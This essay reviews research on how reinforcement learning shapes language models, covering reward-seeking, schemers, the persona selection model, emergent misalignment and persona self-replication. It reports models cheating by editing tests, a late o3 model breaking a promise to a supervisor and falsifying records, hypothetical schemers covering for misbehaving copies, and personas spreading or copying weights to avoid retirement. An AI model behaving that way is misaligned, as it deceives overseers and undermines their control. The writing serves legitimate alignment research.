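They then trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic, with a reward that depended only on whether the model's own answer was correct. In five conditions, each prompt included a suggested answer, which was correct 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the condition. A sixth condition had no suggestions. Each run had 100 updates, and the researchers repeated each condition three times.

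The test of how much wrong hints influenced the model used 512 questions, each with two different incorrect hints. It compared how often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the hint suggested that answer and when the hint suggested the other one. Models trained with hints that were correct at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint. In the other three conditions, wrong hints had almost no effect by the end of training. The Price equation's estimate of the total change, averaged over the three runs, was within 0.033 of the measured change in every condition.

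With four possible answers, as in the researchers' sample question, a guess is right 25% of the time. Copying a hint therefore beats guessing only if hints are right more often than that, which fits the results. This means that following hints helped the model earn reward, so there was selection *for* it in Sober's sense, whereas the trait in the simulation was only a passenger. Following wrong hints was a by-product of the same habit. Dark moths in a mostly sooty wood similarly spread despite being conspicuous on the few clean trees.

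#### Features inside the network

In another experiment, Soubki and colleagues followed features inside Qwen3.5-2B-Base as they trained it on arithmetic word problems for 20 steps. They applied a sparse autoencoder to the model's twelfth layer. This tool breaks a network's internal activity down into many features, some of which correspond to recognizable concepts. From 32,768 features they chose 15: the five with the strongest positive correlation with reward at the start, the five with the strongest negative correlation, and five with almost no correlation.

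Features with a positive correlation generally became more active and those with a negative correlation less active, while the other five mostly stayed near their starting levels. Most of the change happened within the first three to five steps, although the model's answers kept improving after that. The estimated and measured changes from step to step had a correlation of 0.98.

The features were in the first twelve layers, which the researchers had frozen so that each text would always produce the same feature scores. Training changed how often the later layers produced texts that activated those features. The experiment therefore shows that a researcher can use internal features to track a change in a network's outputs, but it does not show that a circuit spread or gained strength.

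### Which training pressures matter?

A trait may be growing for several reasons at once, and developers who want to stop it need to know which. In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for separately measuring the training pressures that make traits more common. Most arguments about how traits spread in training are qualitative, and they think measurements give researchers a shared basis for comparing and testing those arguments. They report verifying the framework in RL training experiments.

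On this view, more varied training should favour strategies that work in many environments, given the same amount of computing. Suppose a run has 10,000 updates, split evenly among its environments. A habit that works in only one environment gets 1,000 updates if there are ten environments, but only ten if there are a thousand. A strategy that works everywhere gets all 10,000 in both cases, provided that what it gains in one environment carries over to the others.

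*Physics of RL* finds the same effect in a mathematical toy model, where the general strategy is to reason about reward. The rarer this reasoning is at the start, the more varied the training must be for it to win. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability can be offset by multiplying the variety by a roughly constant factor. The toy model cannot show how varied real training would have to be, because that depends on how much learning carries over between real environments.

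### Causes or accounts?

Soubki and colleagues' equation follows from definitions, so it could not have failed. The close match in their experiments shows that they could estimate its terms accurately from a limited sample of replies, which is useful but does not confirm a theory of why traits spread.

The word "selection" is also broader here than it seems, because the weight ω measures any change in a reply's probability, whatever caused it. Suppose training on arithmetic also shortens a model's answers about history, because both kinds of answer depend on the same parameters. The equation would put the whole change in the selection term, even though nobody rewarded a history answer.

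Soubki and colleagues partly concede this. They call the Price equation an accounting mechanism for changes that have already happened, and say that forecasting would need further assumptions about how the network changes. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* likewise calls it "an accounting correspondence". Gould's complaint that bookkeeping is not causality therefore applies to traits in training as well as to genes, though developers can still use the accounts to notice that an unwanted trait is growing.

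Predicting which traits will change together in training is much harder than measuring the changes afterwards. *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover. (imperfectly but significantly better than chance)* (megasilverfist, 2026) describes a contest to forecast such changes. Researchers trained a model to show more or less of each of 24 behavioural tendencies and measured how the others changed. The best forecasts correlated with the results at only 0.30 or 0.36, depending on how the organizers scored blank predictions, when the highest achievable score was about 0.85. The training used example replies instead of rewards, so the effects of reinforcement learning might be easier or harder to predict.

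Researchers have to intervene to find causes. Selvendran (2026), in *CO-GRAFT*, did so with agents that search for information to answer questions. He divided their work into four roles: reasoning, deciding whether to search or answer, writing search queries, and extracting the final answer. He then tested all 16 ways of filling these roles with either the agent from before RL or the one from after it.

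He then credited each role with its average contribution across all possible orders of switching the roles from the old agent to the new. If two roles add nothing separately but ten points together, each is credited with five. Writing queries never accounted for more than 15% of the total gain. In smaller models without earlier instruction training, much of the gain required both better reasoning and better search decisions.

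These are facts about causes because they show what happens when someone replaces one part and leaves the rest alone. Splitting the joint gain equally is still a convention because, as Okasha and Otsuka found, there is no single correct way to divide a change between interacting causes. Selvendran's parts are also roles in a task, each performed by a whole network, so a similar experiment on cognitive patterns would require researchers to find the circuits responsible and exchange them.

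### Could a circuit be an outlaw?

An outlaw gene such as the *t* haplotype can spread because reproduction involves two steps. The organism has to survive and breed, and then meiosis determines which of its alleles enter each egg or sperm. The outlaw's gain at the second step can outweigh the harm it does at the first.

Gradient descent has no counterpart to meiosis that a circuit could bias in its own favour, because it adjusts every parameter to improve the same objective. If strengthening a circuit would make the results worse, the next step weakens it. Gradient descent also immediately adjusts the rest of the network to counteract the harm, whereas in a genome a suppressor must first arise by mutation. With an exact gradient and small enough steps, a circuit therefore cannot grow stronger at the objective's expense.

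Real RL is less exact because the training program estimates the gradient from the network's own attempts, and the network's circuits influence those attempts. Suppose a circuit makes the network take the same mediocre approach to a task every time. Every attempt earns about the same reward, so *R* − *b* is close to zero, training barely changes the network, and the circuit keeps its influence even though a better approach exists.

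The circuit still does less than an outlaw gene, because it only holds its position. To spread at the objective's expense, it would have to grow stronger while lowering reward. This can happen by chance for a while, because one reward usually covers a whole attempt, so a successful attempt reinforces its bad steps along with its good ones. Over many attempts, those without the bad steps should receive more reward, and training should correct the error. The error may persist if the network never makes an attempt without the bad steps.

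When a network finds a way to pass faulty tests, its behaviour may be the opposite of what the developers wanted, but it raises the objective, so all the parts of the network that contribute to it gain together. None of them is therefore an outlaw in this sense. Hitchhiking traits are not outlaws either if they merely accompany something that earns reward.

The case for outlaws would be stronger if different parts of a network learned from different signals. Genes in mitochondria and in the nucleus come into conflict because they reach the next generation by different routes. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, deliberately separate what parts of a network learn. When a monitor detects cheating, they confine the resulting updates to a set of parameters that they remove after training. In small models, this also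 prevented some cheating that the monitor had missed. The developers can remove the part that learned to cheat because they decided in advance where it would be, whereas an outlaw that arose by itself would be harder to find.

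## Does the trained policy pursue its reward?

If anything pursues the training objective, the whole policy is a better candidate than any of its parts. Training scores the policy's actions and gives it traits that look designed. A coding agent needs many circuits working together to find and fix bugs, much as a bird needs wings, muscles and nerves to fly. A policy may even have more unity of purpose than an organism, because gradient descent adjusts every circuit to improve the same objective. But even if all the parts of a policy work towards one goal, that goal could be something other than reward.

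### Training objectives and learned objectives

Hubinger and colleagues supplied much of the vocabulary for this question in 2019. They call the training objective the "base objective". They count a network as an optimizer only if it searches through possible actions or plans for ones that score well by a criterion represented inside it, which is the network's learned objective (their word is "mesa-objective"). A network that doesn't search this way has no learned objective, however much reward it earns, just as a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle although only its designer searched for a way to do that.

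"Risks from Learned Optimization" also defines a system's behavioural objective, which is the goal an observer would infer from what the system does. Everything has one, because even a bottle cap can be described as having the goal of behaving exactly as it does. An inferred goal is therefore informative only if it is simpler than a list of the behaviour it is meant to explain.

Different learned objectives can lead to the same reward. Suppose an agent gets a reward for reaching a door, and every door in its training mazes is red. An agent that heads for doors and an agent that heads for red things will do equally well. They will behave differently only in a maze where the doors are blue and something else is red.

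### Is reward the goal?

Some AI researchers used to assume that a capable agent trained by RL would try to get as much reward as possible. Alex Turner argued against this in a 2022 essay called "Reward is not the optimization target". In a later defence of the essay, Turner, who writes as turntrout, recalls that prominent thinkers seemed to treat reward-seeking as true by the definition of RL. His argument runs roughly as follows:

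1. Reward affects a network only by changing its parameters.
2. These changes strengthen the computations that led to the rewarded action.
3. Those computations need not involve any idea of reward.
4. A network that later learns about reward will respond to it according to the goals it already has.
5. A network can therefore earn high reward without pursuing it.

Turner suggested replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater". Suppose a cleaning robot has acquired a drive to put rubbish in bins, and then learns that its reward is a number on a computer it could overwrite. Overwriting the number would not put any rubbish in a bin. The robot also has a reason to leave the number alone, because changing it might lead training to replace the robot's drive with a different one.

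The conclusion is right, but it shows only that a network *can* earn reward without pursuing it. Whether a particular network does so depends on which computations were active when it earned its rewards. Before RL begins, language models have already been trained on a lot of text about tests, examiners and grades. A comment on *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates* suggests that RL strengthens these existing concepts whenever they help a model score well. If a model passes more tests by predicting what they will check, training will strengthen that habit. So Turner's account of how reward works also explains how a reward-seeker could arise.

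A commenter on *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* takes an intermediate position. The commenter doubts that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 would seize control of its own reward if it could, but thinks RL may make sufficiently capable models care at least partly about doing well in training.

### Three kinds of motivation that score equally well

In Mallen and Shlegeris's causal graph, three kinds of pattern can earn the highest possible reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* calls the kind that aims at a long-term effect a schemer, and the mixture of narrow drives a kludge. It treats the reward-seeker as one example of a fitness-seeker, which aims at being selected or at a near cause of being selected. A motivation's "fitness" here is how much influence it ends up with over the AI that developers deploy.

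Another kind of fitness-seeker aims at the return on its current action, which is the sum of the rewards that follow, with later ones discounted:

*G*ₜ = *r*ₜ + γ*r*ₜ₊₁ + γ²*r*ₜ₊₂ + ...

Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.5, and an agent can take a reward of 3 now or a reward of 5 at the next step. An agent that seeks the most total reward over the task will wait for the 5. But waiting has a return of only 2.5, so training reinforces taking the 3, and an agent that seeks return will take it. Language models usually get a single reward at the end of a task, so the two agents behave alike there. A third kind of fitness-seeker tries to influence what the deployed AI does, and will give up reward if that helps it avoid being removed by training.

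All of these can behave identically in training, but they should respond differently to some tests.

| Test | Reward-seeker | Schemer | Kludge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model learns that its grader now rewards the opposite style | Switches style | Switches style, to avoid being trained away | Keeps its style until training changes it |
| Developers offer it control of its own reward, in a sealed test | Sets the reward to maximum | Declines, if accepting might prevent its release | Has no particular interest |
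| It monitors a copy of itself that is misbehaving | Reports the copy, if reporting earns reward | May stay silent to help the copy | Does what it learned to do as a monitor |

The sealed test works only if the model believes the offer. Redwood Research also warns that developers who train away whatever such tests reveal may be left with a model that seeks influence and is harder to detect.

Redwood gives a reason to expect fitness-seekers more than schemers. A schemer needs an extra step of reasoning, roughly "seek reward only while it serves my long-term goal". If seeking reward always serves that goal during training, the circuitry for this step may degrade. The argument is plausible but speculative, and we can't use it to estimate how likely a kludge is.

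Humans are a kludge by this classification, since selection gave our ancestors hunger, fear, lust and affection for their children instead of a desire for inclusive fitness. But this is weak evidence about language models. No animal could have aimed at inclusive fitness before Hamilton defined it, whereas pretraining exposes language models to text about reward before RL begins. An animal's fitness is also determined over a lifetime, while a model gets a score for each attempt, which makes reward much easier to learn to pursue.

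### Changing what o3 believes about its grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether changing a model's beliefs about its grader, the automatic process that scores its outputs, changes how the model behaves. They used copies of o3 saved at four stages of one RL run, which was meant to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training.

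Some of these models reasoned openly about graders. In one case, a user asked a late-stage model for a random odd number, but a stray block of data mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. Written reasoning is not a reliable measure, because a model can act on a belief without writing it down.

To change a model's beliefs, the researchers trained it further on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, using about 4,600 for each belief. They chose this over stating the belief in a prompt because the model might not believe the prompt or might recognize a test. The documents described what the grader rewards but never how AI models behave, so the model could not copy behaviour from them.

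Teaching a model only about the grader would leave the result ambiguous. A model that learns that the grader likes double quotation marks in code might infer that users like them too, and use them for the users' sake. The researchers therefore gave each model two conflicting beliefs, for example that the grader prefers double quotation marks and users prefer single ones. They taught a second copy the reverse. The measure is

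grader gap = (rate of double quotes when the grader prefers them and users do not) − (rate when users prefer them and the grader does not).

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The experiment covered four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. These four parties make six pairs. For each pair, the researchers used three choices of coding style and two directions for each choice, so they trained 36 models for each stage of o3.

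The gap, averaged over 14 coding evaluations, rose between the early and late stages in all three pairs that included the grader. It changed comparatively little in the other three pairs, so later models were not simply more responsive to authority in general. The rise was clear on short Python problems and on a task that involved keeping a promise, but the evidence was mixed on two other evaluations that the researchers examined closely.

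They also used the promise task to study honesty. The model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then cannot finish its work without that tool. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Stage | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
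|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model had broken its promise about 87% of the time before it read any documents. Documents describing a grader that rewards finishing therefore changed little, while documents describing a grader that rewards honesty made it keep its promise most of the time. The difference between early and late models also appeared in a task that gives the model an incentive to falsify records.

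To check the method, the researchers applied it to models whose aims they knew. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, one each to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party for all three on short Python problems, but on the other three evaluations the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. They also tested a version that Redwood Research had trained by RL on coding tasks, which had learned to cheat by editing the tests. Its average grader gap for one style choice was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

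This is good evidence that the late o3 models were not just collections of fixed habits, at least on these tasks. But the evidence comes from a single training run, and the extra training may have changed more than the intended beliefs. The experiment also cannot distinguish reward-seekers from schemers, since both would follow the grader as long as it has power over them. Højmark and colleagues deliberately define reward-seeking broadly enough to include both.

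### The attempt with Olmo 3

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published copies from before and after RL with automatically checked answers. The effect did not appear.

The two models differ in ways that might matter. According to Wolfe's *Olmo 3 and the Open LLM Renaissance*, Olmo 3 comes in versions with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters and lags behind the leading models. A less capable model may gain little from reasoning about its grader, because it is worse at working out what the grader will reward. OpenAI also retrained all of o3's parameters on the invented documents, while vigji trained adapters, small sets of added parameters. That difference is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Højmark and colleagues also used adapters and found large gaps in gpt-oss-120b.

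The method may also have missed reward-seeking that was there. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training procedure many times to get reliable results, and they warn that finding no effect in a new model could just mean the setup was poor. One could check this by training a copy of Olmo to please its grader and seeing whether the method detects that tendency.

RL did change how Olmo reasons about tests. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* compares two 32-billion-parameter versions that differ only in that one had about three more weeks of RL. That version was roughly twice as likely to state that it was being evaluated. This is compatible with vigji's result, because a model can notice a test without caring about the score. Together, the two experiments suggest that RL can produce reward-seeking but does not always do so.

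### Why varied training might matter

*Physics of RL* offers a possible reason why some training runs produce reward-seekers and others do not. In its toy model, each attempt at a task uses either reasoning about reward or habits specific to that task. Both approaches improve with practice and can eventually reach a perfect score. Reasoning about reward spreads if it starts out more successful or improves fast enough to get ahead, but it loses its advantage once the habits catch up.

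A simplified model shows how a variety of environments can help reasoning about reward spread before narrow habits catch up. Suppose this reasoning has an advantage for 1,000 rounds of training, after which the habits catch up. Let *p* be the share of attempts that use it. Each round in each environment raises its log-odds, ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)], by 0.02 × *p*(1 − *p*), and the increase carries over fully to all the other environments. When *p* is small, growth is very slow, because training can strengthen this reasoning only when it occurs.

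If reasoning about reward starts in 1% of attempts, training needs about 5 environments for it to reach half of all attempts before the narrow habits catch up. Training needs about 50 environments if the reasoning starts in 0.1% of attempts, and about 500 if it starts in 0.01%. With only one environment, the reasoning would still be rare when the narrow habits caught up, even if it started in 1% of attempts.

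The toy model's result depends heavily on its assumptions. It treats the two approaches as separate skills, so getting better at programming does not help a model that is also thinking about its grader, though in reality it surely would. Commenters on the post also argued that reasoning about reward takes effort, which may not be worth it if the model needs the narrow skills anyway. They added that arithmetic is useful in many environments, so varied training should favour honest general skills as well as reward-seeking.

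The model could help explain the difference between o3 and Olmo if o3's training was more varied, but neither experiment tested the effect of variety. *Physics of RL* proposes training small language models on different numbers of environments, after measuring how much reasoning about reward helps in each one. Apollo Research's framework for measuring training pressures could help with these experiments.

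### When "the policy maximizes reward" is a prediction

A successful policy does what earns high reward in the situations it was trained on. Saying that it maximizes reward in those situations only restates that training worked. The description fits reward-seekers, schemers and kludges equally well, and would even fit a table listing the best action for every training task.

If the claim means that the policy represents what its grader rewards and acts accordingly, it predicts behaviour in new situations. The policy's behaviour should change when its beliefs about the grader change, as the late o3 model's did on the promise task. This prediction may hold for only some tasks. Højmark and colleagues note that a model might reason about graders when writing code but rely on simple habits in conversation.

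Even a pure reward-seeker becomes hard to predict when it believes that nobody is grading it. Redwood Research thinks such a model might behave as if it were still in training, in case it is. In *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, Redwood expects fitness-seekers to do good work only where someone might check it, which would make them poor at safety research, where mistakes are hard to spot.

A model that does poor work on such tasks may be seeking reward, or it may have only narrow habits and have received little feedback on such work in training. To distinguish these cases, developers could truthfully tell the model that experts will examine the work closely and that its reward will depend on what they find. A reward-seeker that had been cutting corners should improve immediately, while a model that lacks the necessary skills should not.

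## The network or the persona it simulates

A language model's policy covers everything the network might write, including lines for characters who want opposite things, such as the detective and the murderer in a crime novel. So if a chatbot seems to pursue a goal, the goal might belong to the network, or only to the character whose lines the network is writing.

### How predicting text produces characters

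Pre-training trains a network to predict text, most of which was written by people, often about other people. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To predict what David does next, a network has to keep track of what he wants and what Linda doesn't know.

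In the 2022 essay "Simulators", a writer known as janus drew the general conclusion from this that the network is a simulator. Murray Shanahan and colleagues developed the idea in a 2023 paper on role play. On this view, as *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) explains, the network can run any of the characters latent in its training data and has no particular identity of its own.

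In post-training, developers lay out each conversation as a script with lines for a user and an "Assistant", and reinforce the Assistant lines they like. As part of their persona selection model, Marks and colleagues think this mainly refines the network's model of one character, the Assistant, whose traits then explain most of what the chatbot does. Each training example works as evidence about what sort of character would write such a reply.

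Suppose a network initially assigns a 98% probability to the Assistant being a competent, honest programmer, 1.9% to it being a careless one and 0.1% to it being a malicious one. Suppose also that these three kinds of programmer leave a security hole in 1%, 30% and 90% of their programs, respectively. If the network updates by Bayes' theorem, training on insecure programs changes these probabilities as follows.

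| Insecure programs in training | Competent and honest | Careless | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 60% | 35% | 5% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 41% | 59% |

Real training only roughly resembles this. Marks and colleagues think the evidence does not support the strict version, in which post-training only updates the network's predictions.

### Four views of where the agency is

Marks and colleagues use "agency" to mean, roughly, having preferences about the future, reasoning about consequences, and acting to bring about the outcomes one prefers. They describe a range of views about where a chatbot's agency comes from.

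| View | What has goals | Is it enough to understand the Assistant? |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Only the simulated characters, which the network runs as a computer runs programs | Yes |
| Actor | Another human-like character, who plays the Assistant | Only if the actor never distorts the part |
| Router | The characters, and in a limited sense a simple mechanism that chooses between them | No |
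| Shoggoth | The network itself, whose goals may be unlike any character's | No |

A popular drawing shows the network as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from horror fiction, wearing a friendly mask that stands for the persona. On this view, the network could drop the persona in an unusual situation and pursue its own goals. A less alien possibility is that the network is like an unfaithful actor, which Marks and colleagues compare to someone playing Hamlet who has the prince argue for higher pay for actors.

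On another view, the "narrative" view, the network simulates a whole story around the Assistant. If the story is the kind in which a decent person becomes corrupt, the Assistant may turn bad even though no character planned it.

### An objective that no character holds

The router can serve a training objective that none of the characters cares about. Suppose developers reward a chatbot for keeping users talking, and the network can play a tutor, a comedian or a confidant. After each reply, a certain user continues with probability 0.7 for the tutor, 0.8 for the comedian and 0.9 for the confidant. The expected number of replies is 1/(1 − probability), which gives 3.3, 5 and 10. Choosing one character at random for each conversation gives an average of about 6. A router that learns to switch to whichever character holds the user's interest gets close to 10, even if the confidant only wants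 to comfort people.

A honeybee colony is similar in that its system of dances belongs to no single bee. But a router would probably be much cruder than that system. Marks and colleagues expect it to rely on simple pattern-matching, so it might fail in situations unlike its training. Even with a router, the text at any given moment would still come from some character.

A router could also deceive people without any character lying. In another of their examples, a network can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows about them only up to 2020. Developers train the network to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to play an Alice who lies, or it might switch to Bob, who can honestly say he doesn't know. A lie detector built from examples of dishonest characters could easily miss the switch.

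There is reason to expect a language model's goal-directed behaviour to come mostly from the characters it simulates. A pre-trained network can already simulate people pursuing goals, so adapting one of these characters is an easier way to earn reward than building a new agent from nothing. Marks and colleagues compare this to evolution, which turned the same forelimb bones into wings, flippers and hands. However, networks that started from random parameters have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level by reinforcement learning alone, so training can produce goal-directed behaviour without any characters. Marks and colleagues think that much longer post-training would create more opportunity for this to happen in language models.

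### Insecure code and fictional villains

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests. The models then sometimes expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world in conversations unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. According to the persona selection model, it happened because the insecure code was evidence that the Assistant was malicious, and malicious people do other bad things too.

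The explanation is a little too easy. Careless programmers vastly outnumber malicious ones, so if the models had stayed friendly, one could have said that they had learned to play a careless programmer. In the example above, if careless programmers left holes in 60% of their programs instead of 30%, the probability of carelessness after three examples would be 85% and the probability of malice 15%. To predict the result, researchers would have to find out beforehand what the network associates with such code.

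A related result is more persuasive. Training on the same code does not make the model broadly misaligned when the user's request explicitly asks for insecure code. In that context, writing it is no longer a sign of malice.

In 2025, Miles Wang and colleagues applied a sparse autoencoder to GPT-4o's internal activations and found a "toxic persona" feature that became more active in misaligned versions of the model. The model behaved worse when they strengthened the feature and better when they weakened it. The feature was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pre-training text. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found similar features in four open models. Strengthening single features in well-behaved models produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They searched a million web documents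 for the origin of these features and mostly found stories about villains and domination.

This is good evidence that representations of characters cause the misbehaviour. But it doesn't show whether there is anything behind the characters, because an actor or a shoggoth that wanted to play a villain would presumably use the same features.

The villain persona may explain only part of the bad behaviour. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that narrow harmful training also damages a network's general ability to simulate characters, and reports that repeated answers from the same persona become less consistent. If so, some of the bad behaviour comes from this damage rather than from simulating a villain. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) notes that the persona selection model does not predict how coherent the new persona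 will be.

### The Assistant before post-training

If post-training selects an existing kind of character, something like the Assistant should already be present in the pre-trained network. Anthropic describes a test of this with three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Researchers prompted each model to play 275 kinds of character, such as an editor, a jester and a ghost, and recorded the network's average internal activity for each. Subtracting the other characters' average activity from the Assistant's gives a direction called the "Assistant Axis". It closely matched the direction along which the characters varied most. Consultants and analysts were near the Assistant's end, and ghosts and hermits were at the other.

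The pre-trained versions the researchers examined had a very similar axis, associated with therapists, consultants and coaches. Post-training therefore seems to have built on something already there. This is evidence that the Assistant isn't entirely new, but all four views allow a network to reuse old characters.

Pushing activity along the axis, away from the Assistant's end, made models more likely to take on other identities, sometimes with invented careers and names. Limiting how far activity could move in that direction roughly halved the rate of harmful answers to prompts designed to provoke them, without reducing the models' abilities. Models drifted away from the Assistant without any intervention in conversations that resembled therapy or pressed them about their own nature, but stayed close to it in conversations about coding.

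### The coin flip

Marks and colleagues describe a test in which the network continues a user's message instead of writing as the Assistant. In the message, the user explains that a coin flip will decide which of two tasks they request. They will ask for the odds of rolling a seven with two dice if the coin lands heads, or for a program to help poison a city's water if it lands tails. The message breaks off just before the result, and the network has to continue from there.

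Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The researchers repeated the test with 50 variants, pairing each of five tasks Claude prefers with each of five it dislikes and assigning heads and tails both ways. Claude consistently gave the preferred outcome a higher probability, while the pre-trained network it came from usually gave it about 50%.

The next word belongs to the user, so a network that had learned only to write the Assistant's lines should have treated the coin as fair. The result counts against the view that a post-trained network is still purely a predictor. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that it does not distinguish between the other views. The network might have preferences of its own that match the Assistant's. It might have learned to predict stories that go the way the Assistant would like. Or the Assistant's traits might carry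 over to other characters, which is how the operating-system view can explain the result.

*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (Nguyen, 2026) repeated the test on open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, using 400 prompts for each. The bias was small or absent in pre-trained networks. In post-trained models it generally grew with model size, though one small Gemma model slightly favoured the harmful task. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the bias appeared when developers trained the model on pairs of better and worse chat replies. It never appeared in a related model trained on pairs that compared the quality of reasoning instead.

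Nguyen also tested models that other researchers had made misaligned by training them on bad advice. The users in that training data made only ordinary requests, so the data contained no evidence of malicious users. Yet in Qwen 2.5 14B, the probability of the harmless outcome fell from 81% to about 55% after training on risky financial advice. In the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, it fell to about 42%, making the harmful task the more likely prediction. Changing the Assistant's character evidently changes the network's predictions about other people.

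Nguyen concludes that the bias follows the Assistant, but does not determine whether the Assistant's traits are leaking or post-training has given preferences to the whole predictor. He suggests training models to play characters with quite different values and checking whether the coin bias follows those values.

A bias can also arise in the Assistant's own lines, which is easier to reconcile with the operating-system view. In *Value Leakage* (2026), models that had to choose leisure activities at random tended to choose the ones they preferred. When they could use the current time as a source of randomness, the correlation between preference and choice was still 0.53, partly because they often chose a rule for using the time after seeing it. With a tool that flipped a fair coin, the correlation fell to 0.14.

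### Looking for someone behind the mask

If a single agent were playing every character, its own preferences might show up in all of them. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They gave Gemma-3-27B pairs of tasks to choose between and found a direction in its internal activity that predicted which tasks the Assistant would choose. They then prompted the model to play other characters, including an evil one.

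The evil character's preferences correlated at −0.15 with the Assistant's. But when the researchers applied the same direction to the network's activity while it played the evil character, the predictions correlated at +0.24 with that character's preferences. They could also control the choices of six characters by pushing activity up the direction for one task and down it for the other, which changed how often a character chose the first task from about 5% to about 95%.

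The characters seem to share some machinery for representing what they like, but their preferences differ. Gilg and colleagues found no clear preference that held across all of them. This counts somewhat against the shoggoth view, though an agent that rarely interfered might not show up in ordinary choices between tasks. The results were weaker in a larger model, Qwen-3.5-122B, where the same kind of push had no comparable effect.

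Other work suggests that the network treats the Assistant differently from other characters. Asvin G. and Lindsey measured how uncertain networks were about the next word as they read their own and other models' answers to the same 20 prompts. After post-training, each of the five models was more certain when it read its own answers. In a test with one model and eight characters, uncertainty was lowest when the model both wrote and read as the default Assistant. They interpret this as a shift from simulating a character towards "enaction", in which the network treats the Assistant's words as its own actions. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) similarly argues that, to the extent a model has a self, it is the Assistant.

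If this continues, the network and the Assistant may differ less and less, which may make it harder to tell which of them has the goals. A model that adapts its work to its grader, as the late o3 model did, could be a network seeking reward or an Assistant whose personality is to try to score well.

### Is the persona an interactor, a bearer of traits or a replicator?

The persona fits some of the roles in Lloyd's four questions about units of selection better than others. It is a plausible interactor, since users talk to the Assistant and post-training scores the Assistant's responses. But an interactor should interact with its environment as a cohesive whole, and a persona that drifts during a long conversation does so only imperfectly.

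Some traits that look designed belong to the persona and others to the network. Honesty and a dislike of harmful tasks belong to the Assistant, because another character on the same network may lack them. Arithmetic and knowledge of grammar belong to the network, which uses them for every character. Marks and colleagues attribute some strange mistakes, such as miscounting the letters in a word, to the network's limits, just as an author who doesn't know the boiling point of water can't write a character who does.

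A persona may also be copied, unlike a parameter or a circuit during training. People post chatbots' replies online and write about how chatbots behave, and developers collect this text to train the next network. Marks and colleagues say that information about earlier chatbots appears to influence current ones. They cite a 2026 study by Tice and colleagues, who found that adding descriptions of well-behaved or badly behaved AI to the pre-training data shifted the resulting assistant toward the behavior described.

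By Godfrey-Smith's definition, a later Assistant that resembles an earlier one because of such text is a replicate of it. The copying is indirect, as with learned birdsong, because a persona passes from text to parameters and back to text. It is probably also poor, because text from many assistants goes into the same network, where their traits may blend, and developers then change the result in post-training. Later Assistants may therefore inherit traits from earlier ones without anything in the process qualifying as a replicator.

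### Which copy counts?

Whether an AI system has been copied depends on what we take the system to be. *Models differ in identity propensities* lists six possibilities: a single running conversation (an instance), the network's parameters (its weights), all instances running at once, the family of successive versions, the character, and the network together with its memory and tools. In *Where is the Mind?* (2026), the philosophers Beckmann and Butlin discuss a similar choice. If an AI has a mind, it might belong to a persona within one conversation, or to the same persona across all of a model's current conversations.

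Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *The Artificial Self* (2026) that each answer suggests different goals. Kulveit gives these examples in a companion post, *Persona self-replication experiment*.

| What counts as the AI | What it might try to do | How it might spread |
|---|---|---|
| An instance | Keep the user talking | Unclear |
| The weights | Prevent its retirement | By copying the parameters to another computer |
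| A persona | Get into future pre-training data | Through text that makes other networks play it |
| A network with tools | Obtain more tools or a better network | By setting up the whole system elsewhere |

A persona could therefore outlive the network it started on. In 2025 some users of GPT-4o became attached to "awakened" personas, which persuaded them to share prompts that would produce the same persona for others. Personas that persuaded more users would have spread further, whether or not this helped the network's training objective. The episode ended after OpenAI trained its models against such personas, sent suspicious conversations to a different model and finally removed GPT-4o from the chat interface. Users who pasted their conversations into other models usually failed to recreate the persona.

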